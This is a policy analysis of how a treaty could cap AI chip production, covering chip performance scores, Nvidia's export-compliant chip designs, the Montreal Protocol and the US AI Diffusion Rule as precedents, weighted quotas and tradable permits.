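*Relative to the H100. Rubin's bandwidth is Nvidia's announced figure.*

Unlike a peak score, the combined score reflects the H200's advantage over the H100. It would also raise the score of a chip like Nvidia's H20, which has fast memory but a low peak. But it gives the B300 only 2.5, compared with 25 in Epoch AI's index, because it leaves out memory capacity and links. If the regulator counted only DRAM bandwidth, as the export rule does, a chip that used only SRAM would score zero.

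| | Peak score | Peak and bandwidth | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of testing | Low: documents and sampled chips | Slightly higher | High: full racks and expert programmers |
| Main disputes | Which number formats count | How much weight memory gets | Workload, waiting times, software and server design |
| Stability | Fixed unless hidden circuits or speed are unlocked | Same as for peak | Changes with each major software update |
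| Largest error | Ignores memory, links and software | Ignores links, memory capacity and software | May not represent future uses |

A benchmark comes closest to measuring what a cap is meant to limit, but it is the weakest basis for a quota that manufacturers must plan around and rival governments must accept. It would work better as a regular check on a simpler score. If a year's benchmarks showed that agentic capacity per unit of quota had risen by 77 percent, the parties would know how much the cap had loosened and could negotiate a lower one.

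## How designers adapt chips to a numerical limit

Since 2022, US export rules have limited which AI chips Nvidia can sell in China, and Nvidia has designed chips to comply. Those chips are the best available evidence of which features a manufacturer gives up to meet a numerical limit and which it keeps.

### Slower links: the A800 and H800

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Designers could therefore avoid the restriction by reducing either figure below its threshold.

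The A100 had a TPP of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia could have complied by slowing the chip's arithmetic by 4 percent, but it instead cut the link speed by a third and sold the result in China as the A800. It also slowed the links on the H100, whose TPP was more than three times the limit, and called that version the H800. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) notes that both used basically the same silicon as the originals, although the H800 also lost 64-bit performance, which AI hardly needs.

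| Chip | Peak dense 16-bit performance (trillion FLOP/s) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Link speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 2.0 | 600 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 2.0 | 400 |
| H100 | 990 | 15,832 | 3.35 | 900 |
| H800 | 990 | 15,832 | 3.35 | 400 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 900 |
| RTX 4090 | 330 | 5,285 | 1.0 | 64 |
| RTX 4090D | 294 | 4,707 | 1.0 | 64 |

The slow links hindered training, but software could partly compensate. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, DeepSeek reportedly used a few thousand H800s and reorganised how the chips shared the work.

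In October 2023, regulators dropped the link test, and both chips then needed a licence.

### Less arithmetic: the RTX 4090D and H20

The link test had kept gaming cards out of the rule because their links are slow. CNAS's *America's commercial sanctions on China could get much worse* had warned that a limit based purely on computing power could also cover gaming cards. Under the new rule, a gaming card was exempt only if its TPP was below 4,800, and Nvidia's RTX 4090 exceeded that limit by about 10 percent.

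Around the end of 2023, Nvidia released the RTX 4090D for China. It has 14,592 processing cores, compared with 16,384 in the RTX 4090, which lowers its TPP by 11 percent to about 4,700, just under the 4,800 threshold. Its memory is as fast as the RTX 4090's. A data-centre chip with the same figures would have needed a licence because of its performance density, but the density test didn't apply to gaming cards. Regulators kept the 4,800 threshold when they revised the rules in January 2025.

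Nvidia designed the H20 for data centres. The 2023 rule had a lighter licensing procedure for less powerful chips, which started at a TPP of 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6, and at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, so it fell just outside both. Nvidia's two smaller chips for China also came close, the L20 with a density of 3.14 and the L2 with a TPP of 1,544.

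The H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed. But the limit no longer covered link speed, so Nvidia restored the full 900 gigabytes per second. The H20 also has 19 percent more memory bandwidth than the H100, because the limit had never covered memory bandwidth.

IFP's *The H20 Problem* described the H20 as 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference (running trained models). ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* gave the same figure for peak tokens per second, and said the delay between tokens was 25 percent shorter when the chip serves few users at once. Both publications argued for a ban, but 20 percent is about the gain expected from the H20's higher memory bandwidth. The advantage disappears when arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, as the roofline calculation shows for the same neural-network layer as before.

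| Task | Limit on an H100 | Limit on an H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Generating text for 1 user | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Generating text for 64 users | 210 | 148 |
| Generating text for 512 users | 990 | 148 |
| Training, 8,192 tokens at once | 990 | 148 |

*Limits in trillions of 16-bit operations per second.*

The H20 falls behind at about 45 users. Long conversations would raise that number because they need larger caches. The H20 is a poor chip for training, so the rule achieved part of its purpose.

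Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the B300, the best chip available in the United States in 2025, had 23.6 times the TPP of the H20, the best chip Nvidia could export to China. The B300 had only twice the H20's memory bandwidth, which the rule didn't limit.

### Limits on memory

In December 2024, regulators restricted exports of HBM but exempted memory already packaged with a processor, so sales of the H20 continued. In April 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs* reported that AMD's MI308 also came under restrictions.

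Nvidia needed only weeks to respond to the 2022 rule because it could modify dies it was already making. Regulators took about a year to respond to the A800 and more than a year to respond to the H20.

The January 2026 policy on exports to China limits memory bandwidth as well as TPP, and two other conditions would make it difficult to sell another chip like the H20 there. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the policy covers only chips that were on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so a manufacturer can't design a new chip to fit the limits. For each model, the total TPP shipped to China also may not exceed half of the total shipped to US customers, which rules out a chip made only for China because it has no US sales.

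A worldwide production cap couldn't use either condition. It would leave no unrestricted market for comparison, and allowing only existing models would ban every new design.

### What designers could do from scratch

Nvidia's export chips were modified versions of existing products. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) studied how well a chip could perform if it were designed for the limits from the start. They worked out which features are constrained by the US limits on TPP, link bandwidth and performance density, then simulated a wide range of compliant designs running language models.

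The best compliant designs were 4 percent faster than the restricted chip used as the baseline at processing a user's prompt (prefill) and 27 percent faster at writing the answer (decoding). Designers could therefore comply with the rules without slowing inference. The gain was larger for decoding because TPP doesn't count memory bandwidth, which usually limits decoding speed.

Other simulations show that decoding can require little arithmetic hardware. In *A Hardware Evaluation Framework for Large Language Model Inference*, Zhang, Ning and colleagues (2023) tested a design with less arithmetic hardware and 57.8 percent of the original die area. Prefill took 3.25 times as long, but decoding was only 0.1 percent slower. *SPAD* (2025) modelled an H100 with half its arithmetic capacity and found that decoding was 22 percent slower. The slowdown was probably larger because the simulated chip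 was serving more users at once. Cutting the H100's memory bandwidth by 40 percent slowed prefill by only 17 percent, so *SPAD* proposes separate chips for prefill and decoding.

These results come from models of chips that nobody has built, and they concern inference. Training needs much more arithmetic, so a limit on TPP would constrain it more.

Ning and Wentzlaff recommend limiting a chip's architecture (how its parts are arranged and sized) as well as its performance. Chips with the same theoretical speed can differ widely on real workloads. When the researchers combined performance measures with architectural constraints, that spread was up to 42.4 times narrower than with theoretical speed alone. They also suggest distinguishing gaming chips from data-centre chips by their architecture instead of by how companies market them. Requiring a gaming chip's design to limit its AI performance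 would be a stricter test than the one the RTX 4090D passed.

The narrower spread would make a score fairer, but the spread may not stay narrow. Designers would adapt to the architectural limits just as they adapted to TPP, and the features that matter today may not matter for the next kind of AI model.

### The 1981 limit on Japanese cars

The US export rules set thresholds for individual chips, while a production cap limits total production. The best-documented precedent for a cap on units comes from the car industry.

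In 1981, under pressure from the United States, Japan agreed to limit its car exports there. The limit was 1.68 million cars a year at first, 1.85 million from 1984 and 2.3 million from 1985, according to *Auto Prices and Exchange Rates* (2007). The limit applied to the number of cars, whatever their size or price.

*Quality Change Under Trade Restraints in Japanese Autos* (Feenstra, 1988) compared Japanese cars, which were subject to a limit on numbers, with Japanese compact trucks, which faced a 25 percent tariff instead. Between 1979 and 1985, the imported cars became substantially better, while the evidence for trucks was ambiguous. The comparison is useful because general progress in Japanese engineering should have improved both.

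The difference arises because a limit on the number of cars adds the same amount to the price of each one. If the right to export one car becomes worth $1,000, a $5,000 car now costs $6,000 and a $10,000 car costs $11,000. The better car used to cost twice as much as the basic one and now costs only 83 percent more, so more buyers choose it. A 25 percent tariff raises the prices to $6,250 and $12,500, so the better car still costs twice as much.

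After 1981, manufacturers added features partly to make the most of each export permit, and buyers didn't get full value from the better cars. In a separate analysis of those features, Feenstra estimated that the waste was a quarter to a third of the value of the upgrading.

Japanese carmakers also avoided the limit by moving production to the United States, since it applied only to cars made in Japan. This began in 1982, when Honda opened a plant in Ohio. If some producing countries refused to join a chip cap, companies could avoid it in the same way by moving production there.

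The price effect could be stronger for chips. If the right to make one package became worth $20,000, a $5,000 chip would cost $25,000 and a $40,000 chip would cost $60,000. The large chip would then cost 2.4 times as much as the small one, down from eight times.

### One market and the whole world

Both precedents involve a single national market. Nvidia could sell its best chips almost everywhere outside China, so the H20 was a sideline. Under a worldwide cap, Nvidia's main products would have to comply, and its engineers would have several years to design them around the limit. They would probably adapt more thoroughly than they did with the H20.

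*U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Chinese buyers could also use restricted chips over the internet until a new US rule closed that loophole in November 2026. Companies that could rent full-speed chips abroad had less need for adapted ones, so demand for adapted chips would be higher if nobody could get around the limit this way.

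A threshold also gives designers a different incentive from a quota. Nvidia could sell as many H20s as customers wanted, provided each chip was below the limits, and would have lost that freedom if the chip's TPP had been slightly above them. Under a quota on total TPP, a chip that scores 1 percent higher uses 1 percent more of the quota, so designers would have no reason to aim for a particular score and would try to get the most value from each unit of quota. The export chips are therefore better evidence of which features designers would favour under a quota than of how much they would favour them.

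### The likely response to each unit

Under a unit cap, manufacturers would stop making small chips and make the largest packages they could, adding dies and memory as Nvidia and TSMC already plan to do. The extreme case is Cerebras's wafer-sized processor, which has about 57 times the area of an H100's die but would still count as one unit. Its design would be expensive to copy, but a valuable enough quota could justify the cost.

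A wafer cap rewards performance per square millimetre, so designers would remove circuits that AI doesn't need. Nvidia has already done this with 64-bit arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that AMD's best chip of 2025 was 63 times as fast as Nvidia's with 64-bit numbers, but only 12 percent faster with 16-bit ones.

Designers could also specialise chips by task. If the small decoding design that Zhang and colleagues simulated performed as predicted, the same area of silicon would provide about 70 percent more chips and about 70 percent more decoding capacity. It would provide only about half the prefill capacity, so manufacturers would still need to make other chips to process prompts.

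Some companies are trying more extreme specialisation. Techzine's *Why etching LLMs into silicon won't remove the biggest bottleneck* reports that AMD has bought Taalas, a specialist in inference chips, and describes an internal Google chip that hardwires parts of the Gemini model's architecture. A fixed circuit can take up less space than a programmable one that does the same job, so more companies would use them if wafers were scarce enough, despite the risk that the circuit may be useless for the next model.

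Under an HBM cap, manufacturers would turn to other kinds of memory. The shortage of HBM has already prompted such designs. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) proposes a decoding chip with less arithmetic capacity than a data-centre GPU and a large amount of ordinary memory, partly because HBM and advanced packaging are sold out. The chip would generate text more slowly for each user and is not meant to compete for the largest data centres.

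The effect of slower memory depends on the job. Suppose a chip must read 30 gigabytes of weights for every token. At the 22 terabytes per second Nvidia has announced for Rubin, it could generate up to about 730 tokens per second for one user. With ordinary memory at 1 terabyte per second, it could generate about 33, which is faster than most people read but slow for an AI agent working through a long task.

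On-chip SRAM is much faster than ordinary memory but holds far less data. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a memory bandwidth of roughly 80 terabytes per second for Groq's processor, more than three times Rubin's, but one chip holds far too little data to run a large model on its own. An HBM cap would probably lead companies to use SRAM where speed matters most and ordinary memory where cost matters most.

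A cap on peak performance would push designers towards faster memory, faster links and anything else that keeps the arithmetic circuits busy. This would reverse a long trend of peak performance growing faster than memory bandwidth. From the A100 to the B200, Nvidia's 16-bit performance grew about sevenfold and memory bandwidth only fourfold. Designers would also remove peak speed that customers rarely use, such as the B300's extra 4-bit performance, because it would use up quota.

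If a cap allowed the total TPP of one million H100s, manufacturers could instead make 6.7 million H20s, which would have eight times the combined memory bandwidth and so eight times the capacity for work limited by it. But they would need 6.7 times as many processor dies and more than 6.7 times as much HBM, so they would make such chips only if quota were much scarcer than silicon and memory. HBM was so short in late 2026 that they couldn't have made nearly that many.

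## Writing a quota weighted by performance

A weighted quota gives each type of chip a weight, multiplies the weight by the number of chips made, and limits the sum:

q₁w₁ + q₂w₂ + … + qₙwₙ ≤ Q

Here *q* is the number of chips of one type that factories make in a year, *w* is that type's weight, and *Q* is the quota. Any of the caps discussed so far can take this form. Setting every weight to 1 gives a unit cap, and setting each weight to the number of wafers a chip takes to make gives a wafer cap. If the weight is TPP, the US export-control score based on peak speed, the quota limits total computing performance.

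### How the Montreal Protocol weights chemicals

Governments have used this formula since the late 1980s. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, requires each country to multiply the tonnes it produces of each chemical by a damage factor. The factor is the ozone damage a tonne of the chemical does relative to a tonne of CFC-11, a gas once used in foam and refrigeration. CFC-11 has a factor of 1, the solvent CFC-113 has 0.8, and the refrigerant CFC-115 has 0.6.

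A country with a limit of 10,000 weighted tonnes could make 6,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and 5,000 tonnes of CFC-113. If it gave up 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11, it could make another 1,250 tonnes of CFC-113. The treaty limits the total damage and lets the country choose the chemicals.

However, the treaty doesn't let a country give up CFCs to make more halons, which firefighters used in extinguishers. Halons have factors from 3 to 10, but they fall under a separate limit. When a country destroys chemicals by approved methods, the Protocol subtracts them from the country's production total. A chip regulator could do the same for packages that a manufacturer destroys in front of inspectors.

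If the parties can't agree on a new factor by consensus, they can change it by a two-thirds vote that binds every member. They have rarely used this power. The treaty still gives halon-1211 a factor of 3, although later scientific assessments put it at about 7. The error did little harm because the limit on halons was falling to zero, and the factors don't affect a limit of zero. A chip quota above zero would depend on its weights for as long as it lasted.

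Chips also differ from these chemicals in that new types appear every year. The Protocol covers only the substances in its annexes, so n-propyl bromide, a solvent that harms the ozone layer, is not controlled. If a chip treaty used a list like this, a manufacturer could escape the quota by releasing a new model. It would be safer to forbid production of any new AI chip until the regulator has given it a weight.

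### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration wrote weighted limits for AI chips into its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule limited how much computing American companies could export to most countries. Close allies such as Japan and the United Kingdom had no fixed allocation, and the strict controls on China stayed in place. Every other country, including India and Poland, got the same allocation, which eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability* set at 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027.

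An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 790 million TPP equals about 49,900 H100s. The rule's other limits also come to round numbers of H100s, so the officials probably started from 50,000.

| Limit in the rule | TPP | H100s | Rubins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exemption, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 190 |
| Country allocation, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,900 | 5,600 |
| Country allocation with government assurances | 1.58 billion | 99,800 | 11,300 |
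| Approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 4,500 |
| Approved company in one country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | 36,200 |

*Rubin's TPP is at least 140,000, so the last column gives the most Rubins that each limit could allow.*

Nvidia hadn't launched Rubin when the rule came out, but the formula already covered it. A country could have taken its allocation as older chips, newer chips or a mixture. A limit of 50,000 "advanced GPUs" would have allowed 50,000 Rubins, with almost nine times as much computing performance as the allocation.

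The approved companies were data-centre operators that met US security standards. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* also puts their final allocation at up to 320,000 advanced GPUs. The rule scheduled that allocation to grow eightfold in two years, while the country allocation stayed flat. Officials aimed to keep these companies about a year behind the cluster size needed to train the most advanced models.

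According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, an approved company's chips didn't count against its host country's allocation. Two such companies could therefore have held 640,000 H100s in a country whose own allocation was 50,000. The allocation limited one route for buying chips, but the rule didn't limit a country's total. A production treaty with a similar exemption would also fail to limit total production.

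The rule described the country allocation as a "cumulative installed base", but BIS planned to measure it by adding up the TPP of all chips licensed since the start of 2025. Chips exported before then didn't count, and the text made no deduction for chips that later broke, although approved companies did get that deduction. A drafter who wants to limit a stock of chips has to define how chips leave the count as well as how they enter it.

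BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the allocations were still in the federal regulations in June 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded them that November. No country's allocation ever came into use, so the rule shows how to write a weighted quota but not how well one works.

### The volume limit for chips sold to China

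The January 2026 US policy on chip exports to China limits volume as well as each chip's TPP and memory bandwidth. In its explanation, the Bureau of Industry and Security says that shipments of a product to China may not exceed 50 percent of its shipments to US customers. The regulation itself counts both sets of shipments in aggregate TPP, from the product's launch to the date of the licence application.

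The choice of unit makes no difference when one product is on both sides:

(number sent to China × TPP) ≤ 0.5 × (number sold in the US × TPP)

The TPP cancels, leaving a limit on the number of chips. The weights would matter only if officials pooled several products. The regulation refers to "the AI commodities described in the license application", in the plural, so a company might argue for pooling. But the explanation compares each product with its own US sales.

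*Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that the limit allows almost 900,000 H200-equivalents, more than twice what CNAS expected Chinese factories to produce in 2026. The paper starts from an estimate that Nvidia had sold two million H200s and assumes that 85 percent went to US customers. The limit allows half of those 1.7 million chips, or 850,000. AMD had sold MI325Xs equivalent to 97,000 H200s, and the same calculation adds about 41,000.

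The 85 percent is the weakest part of the estimate. CNAS based it on where the world's AI supercomputers were in early 2025, not on H200 sales. If US customers had bought only 70 percent of the H200s, China could buy 700,000 of them. But CNAS included only the H200 and MI325X. If the government licensed every chip below the two ceilings, the total would be 2.3 million H200-equivalents.

Even the lower figure is about 18 times what the Diffusion Rule would have allocated to India or Poland, excluding approved companies. CNAS also points out that officials can change the policy or approve exports above the limit, so it doesn't bind them as a treaty would.

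US customers have moved on to newer chips, so CNAS expects the limit for the H200 to grow little. But if officials raised both ceilings enough to admit the B200, China could also buy up to half as many B200s as US customers had bought. Because the volume limit depends on past sales, the ceilings on each chip restrict China's purchases more than the volume limit does.

### Thresholds that roll and limits set as shares

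In an August 2025 letter to the Commerce Secretary, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) had proposed a different arrangement, a "rolling technical threshold". It would let American companies sell China only chips that were at most slightly better than the best that Chinese factories could make in commercial quantities. US intelligence agencies would assess those Chinese chips every year, and BIS would then set limits on TPP, performance density, link speed and memory bandwidth.

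The committee combined the threshold with a limit on China's aggregate computing power, which it wanted to hold to 10 percent of the US total, counting both imports and chips made in China. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, feared "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips" if the rules limited only each chip's specifications. The letter left the exact metrics for later work with BIS, so it didn't specify how to add different chips together.

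A limit of 10 percent also grows with the US total. CNAS estimates that US computing has historically grown about threefold a year. At that rate, if the United States had 20 million H100-equivalents in the first year, China's limit would be 2 million that year, 6 million in the second and 18 million in the third.

The Diffusion Rule used shares too. The most trusted companies could place up to 25 percent of their computing in countries other than the United States and its close allies, and up to 7 percent in any one of those countries. Shares like these work well for dividing a quota between countries, but the quota itself still needs a fixed number, because shares don't limit how much the total can grow.

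BIS again used a fixed amount of TPP in its November 2026 rule on remote access. According to Morrison Foerster, an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, to companies from China or other embargoed countries. One rack of 72 Rubins, at 140,000 TPP each, would fall below the threshold, and two racks would exceed it. Operators can't avoid the rule by dividing the chips among several sites, because the rule combines the TPP of data centres that share work over a network.

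### One quota shared by three chips

Suppose a treaty lets a company make chips with a combined TPP of 15.83 billion, equal to that of one million H100s. The company wants to make 200,000 H200s for customers who already use them, 100,000 B300s, and as many Rubins as the rest of its quota allows.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Number made | TPP used (billions) | Share of quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 200,000 | 3.17 | 20% |
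| B300 | 60,000 | 100,000 | 6.00 | 38% |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 47,600 | 6.66 | 42% |
| Total | | 347,600 | 15.83 | 100% |

If orders for the H200 fell by 10,000, the company could make about 1,130 more Rubins. It could also use its whole quota on a million H200s or about 113,000 Rubins. The regulator doesn't need to approve the mix, because each of these plans uses the same total TPP.

The result depends heavily on how the treaty scores performance. If it used dense 16-bit speed instead of TPP, the plan in the table would use only about 65 percent of the quota. A B300 would then count as 2.5 H100s instead of 3.8, and a Rubin as four instead of almost nine. The company could use the remaining 35 percent to make another 88,000 Rubins, nearly three times as many as before.

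### One score or several

A quota in TPP alone would favour chips like Nvidia's H20, because TPP leaves out memory bandwidth. The drafters could use a combined score (the square root of TPP times bandwidth), or set separate quotas for TPP and bandwidth and make manufacturers comply with both. The table shows how many chips of one type each rule would allow in place of a million H100s.

| Rule | H20s | H200s | Rubins |
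|---|---|---|---|
| TPP only | 6.7 million | 1 million | 113,000 |
| Combined score | 2.4 million | 835,000 | 131,000 |
| Separate quotas for TPP and bandwidth | 838,000 | 698,000 | 113,000 |

Separate quotas are the strictest of the three for the H20, because its low TPP can't offset its high bandwidth. The combined score favors Rubin slightly more than TPP alone does, because Rubin's bandwidth has grown less than its arithmetic speed.

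Under separate quotas, a company that makes several products could give up a few chips of one kind to make many more of another. A company that made only Rubins would use all its TPP quota but just 74 percent of its bandwidth quota. By giving up about 4,000 of its 113,000 Rubins, it could add 238,000 H20s and use up both quotas. The H20s would account for 28 percent of its memory bandwidth quota. The drafters would have to decide whether this was acceptable, since neither total would exceed its limit.

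Each additional quota also gives the parties another total to negotiate and inspect. Two quotas are probably manageable, but four, one for each of the House committee's metrics, would be hard to justify. One of those metrics, performance density, can't be added up across chips, since ten chips that each have a density of 20 don't have a combined density of 200.

### Fixed or updated weights

A regulator could fix a chip's weight when the manufacturer registers the design, or revise it as software improves and testers learn more. Fixed weights are easier to plan around, but they make any mistake permanent and don't account for later software that gets more work out of the same chip.

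Suppose tests show that every chip does 77 percent more useful work per unit of TPP than a year earlier, the gain Epoch AI found for agentic work. The regulator could divide the quota by 1.77, which has the same effect as multiplying every weight by 1.77 but changes one number instead of hundreds. The regulator needs to revise individual weights only when some chips have gained much more than others.

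Whatever the schedule, the quota's unit must stay the same. If the regulator gave each generation's leading chip a weight of 1, a quota of one million would first allow a million H100s and later a million Rubins, so the weighted quota would have become a cap on the number of chips.

The treaty should list each chip's weight as well as the formula, because people read specifications differently. *AI Cap-and-Trade* gives the H100's maximum 16-bit speed as 133.8 trillion operations per second, which is the speed of the chip's ordinary circuits. Its matrix circuits, which perform most AI computation, reach 989.5 trillion. A weight based on the lower figure would let a manufacturer make 7.4 times as many H100s under the same quota.

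### Who revises the weights

The Montreal Protocol separates expert advice from decision-making. Panels of scientists and engineers report at least every four years, and governments then vote. A four-year cycle would be too slow for chips because Nvidia releases a new generation about every two years, so a generation could be released and replaced between reports.

The US rules can change faster because one agency writes them. Neither China nor the United States would accept the other's agency as the judge of its chips. The House committee's annual assessment would also be hard for the other parties to accept, because it depends on secret intelligence that the United States couldn't show them.

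A treaty could make most of the work of scoring new chips mechanical. The manufacturer would declare a chip's speeds, a joint technical body would apply the formula, and the score would take effect after, say, 60 days unless a party objected. If two laboratories disagreed, the higher score could apply until they resolved the difference. That would discourage manufacturers from delaying but tempt governments to exaggerate the scores of foreign chips, so the provisional score should never exceed the dense peak calculated from the design documents.

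Changes to the formula need a political decision and a longer notice period. Manufacturers order wafers and memory many months ahead, so a new formula might apply only to quotas that begin at least two years later. The treaty also has to specify what happens if the parties can't agree on a change. Keeping the old formula is the obvious default, although it favours whichever party benefits from that formula's flaws.

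### A floor for small chips and small producers

If a quota covered every chip, phone processors would soon use it up. A phone processor that does 35 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 280. If manufacturers made 200 million of them a year, their total TPP would be 56 billion, or three and a half times the quota in the example above. The treaty therefore needs a performance threshold below which chips don't count toward the quota.

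A high floor would make the quota easy to design around. If the floor were 4,800, the main US export threshold, a chip with a TPP of 4,800 would use 4,800 units of quota and a chip with a TPP of 4,799 would use none. Manufacturers could make as many H20s as they liked. With a floor of 500, the H20 would count and most phone chips would not. Designers could still make a chip just below 500, but it would take 32 of them to match one H100, and connecting that many would be expensive.

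Ordinary devices would eventually reach a floor of 500 as well. The drafters could borrow the House committee's rolling threshold and raise the floor in line with the best phone and laptop processors. They would have to exclude any processor that companies buy in bulk for data centres, or manufacturers could push up the floor by selling AI chips as laptop parts.

A quota could exempt small producers. A start-up that makes a few hundred test chips adds almost nothing to the world total, and applying for a quota might take longer than making the chips. The Diffusion Rule had a comparable exemption for buyers, each of whom could get 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the rule streamlined licensing for both small and large chip orders.

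Small exemptions can together exceed a quota. The country allocation counted only licensed chips, so exempt purchases didn't use any of it. Thirty buyers using the full exemption would have imported more in one year than their country's three-year allocation. A production treaty could prevent this by capping total exempt production. It should also treat companies with the same parent as one producer, so that a large manufacturer can't gain exemptions by splitting into small companies.

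### Unused quota

A manufacturer can't hit a quota exactly because it doesn't know in advance how many dies will work, so it will usually aim a little low. Letting it carry over a few percent of its quota would avoid a rush to finish or hold back chips in December.

Unlimited carry-over would be dangerous because a company that left 20 percent of its quota unused each year for three years could produce 60 percent above its normal limit in the fourth. The European Union's carbon market also let companies save unused permits, and by 2013, after a recession, they had about two billion spare, roughly a year's worth of emissions.

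Saved quota would also gain value as software and memory improved. If useful work per unit of TPP rose by 77 percent two years in a row, a unit saved at the start would allow about three times as much useful work at the end. A treaty could limit this by letting companies carry over at most 5 percent of their quota and by cancelling whatever they hadn't used after a year. The Montreal Protocol is stricter, setting a new limit for each year and allowing no carry-over.

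### Tradable permits

Plan A, the scenario from the AI Futures Project, includes tradable permits for computing hardware. Under such a system, the regulator divides the quota into permits, perhaps of one million TPP each. A manufacturer must hold enough permits to cover its production and can buy more from a company that needs fewer. A company that can earn more from each unit of TPP will outbid the others, so the regulator doesn't have to choose between Nvidia, Google and AMD.

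The most contentious step is handing out the permits. *AI Cap-and-Trade*, which would limit the computation used to run AI models and not the production of chips, describes the main methods. Under grandfathering, each company gets a fraction of its past level:

permits = γ × past level

If γ is 0.8, a company that made 10 billion TPP of chips in the reference year gets permits for 8 billion. This rule is simple, but a new company gets no permits and has to buy them from its competitors. The reference year should come before the negotiations, since companies would otherwise increase production to earn a larger share.

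Carbon markets more often use benchmarking. A steelmaker gets permits for each tonne of steel it makes, based on the emissions of an efficient plant, and according to the paper, the steelmaker's output has no limit. This works because the market limits emissions, not steel. The treaty limits chip output itself, so benchmarking would give companies more permits whenever they made more chips.

Governments could also auction the permits. If the right to make one H100's worth of computing sold for $20,000, a quota of one million H100-equivalents would raise $20 billion a year. In carbon markets, governments often give permits away instead, to discourage companies from moving to countries with looser rules. That concern would be smaller under a chip treaty that covered every country with advanced chip factories.

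Errors in the weights do more damage if companies can trade permits. If one chip's weight is too low, its manufacturer can outbid everyone else for permits, so the permits go to the chip that the formula undercounts. When the United States let companies trade production allowances for CFCs, it cancelled 1 percent of the amount in each trade, so trading slightly reduced the total. A chip regulator could do the same, but 1 percent wouldn't make up for a weight that was wrong by half.

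A company with enough money could also use permits to hold back its competitors. Nvidia, for example, could buy more permits than it needed so that AMD couldn't expand. California's carbon market limits how many permits one company may hold, and a chip market would need a similar rule. Rival governments might object to trade across borders, since selling permits to China would mean giving up computing power to a competitor. They could allow trading within each country's share and require government approval for any other trade.

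### Industry's objections

Chip companies opposed the Diffusion Rule, and they would have stronger reasons to oppose a production quota. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS abandoned the rule amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, Harithas (2025) called the rule sweeping and interventionist because it dictated who could import chips, how many, and where and how securely they could be used.

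Nvidia complained at the time that the rule would control technology already common in gaming PCs. The drafters could answer that complaint by changing either the floor or the definition of an AI chip. It isn't an argument against weighting, since a unit cap would need the same definition and would count a gaming card the same as a Rubin.

Companies also argued that limits on American exports would hand the market to foreign competitors. This is a good objection to a national rule. A treaty would answer it only if it covered Huawei and the Chinese factories that make its chips. If China stayed out, Huawei could sell to the customers that Nvidia could no longer supply, although the shortage of high-bandwidth memory would limit how many chips it could sell at first.

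Manufacturers also need to plan ahead, because a new chip takes years to design. BIS published three years of allocations to help them plan, but set none for after 2027. A manufacturer that began designing a chip in 2025 might have started selling it without knowing the limit. Fixing each chip's weight at registration would remove some of this uncertainty, and publishing quotas several years ahead would remove more.

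A manufacturer might also complain that it has to use quota on speed its customers don't want, such as the B300's extra 4-bit speed. Nvidia could solve this by permanently disabling some of the 4-bit circuits. That would lower the chip's score from 60,000 to 40,000 and let Nvidia make 50 percent more chips.

Weighting takes away much of the reward for making faster chips, which is the objection a treaty can't fully answer. Under a TPP quota, a company that doubles a chip's speed can sell only half as many. Supporters of a cap would reply that this is its purpose. Manufacturers could still profit from making chips cheaper, more reliable or more energy-efficient. They could also profit from better links, larger memories and better software. TPP doesn't count these improvements, which would let the chips made under the same quota do more AI work every year.

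## Projecting installed compute under each kind of cap

Drafters can estimate how a cap on annual output affects the installed stock of working chips with one equation:

S(next year) = S(this year) − R + Q × p

*S* is the installed stock in H100-equivalents. *R* is the capacity of the chips that fail or that owners retire during the year. *Q* is the number of units the cap allows, and *p* is the computing performance of each unit. Under a chip cap, *p* is the performance of the average chip. Under a wafer cap, *p* is the combined performance of the chips from one wafer. Under a performance cap, *p* is always 1.

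The treaty sets only *Q*. Chip designers determine *p*, and data-centre owners largely determine *R*.

### How long AI chips stay in service

The evidence on chip lifetimes is thin. Epoch AI thinks a typical Nvidia data-centre chip probably lasts three to six years. It leaves retirements out of its sales totals, partly because exact lifetimes are disputed and partly because most of the world's AI chips are too new for retirements to matter much yet.

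Owners may retire a chip long before it fails, because a newer one does more computing with the same electricity. An A100 provides about 0.8 H100-equivalents per kilowatt of rated power, and a B300 about 1.8. A company that is short of power can therefore more than double its computing by replacing its A100s with B300s.

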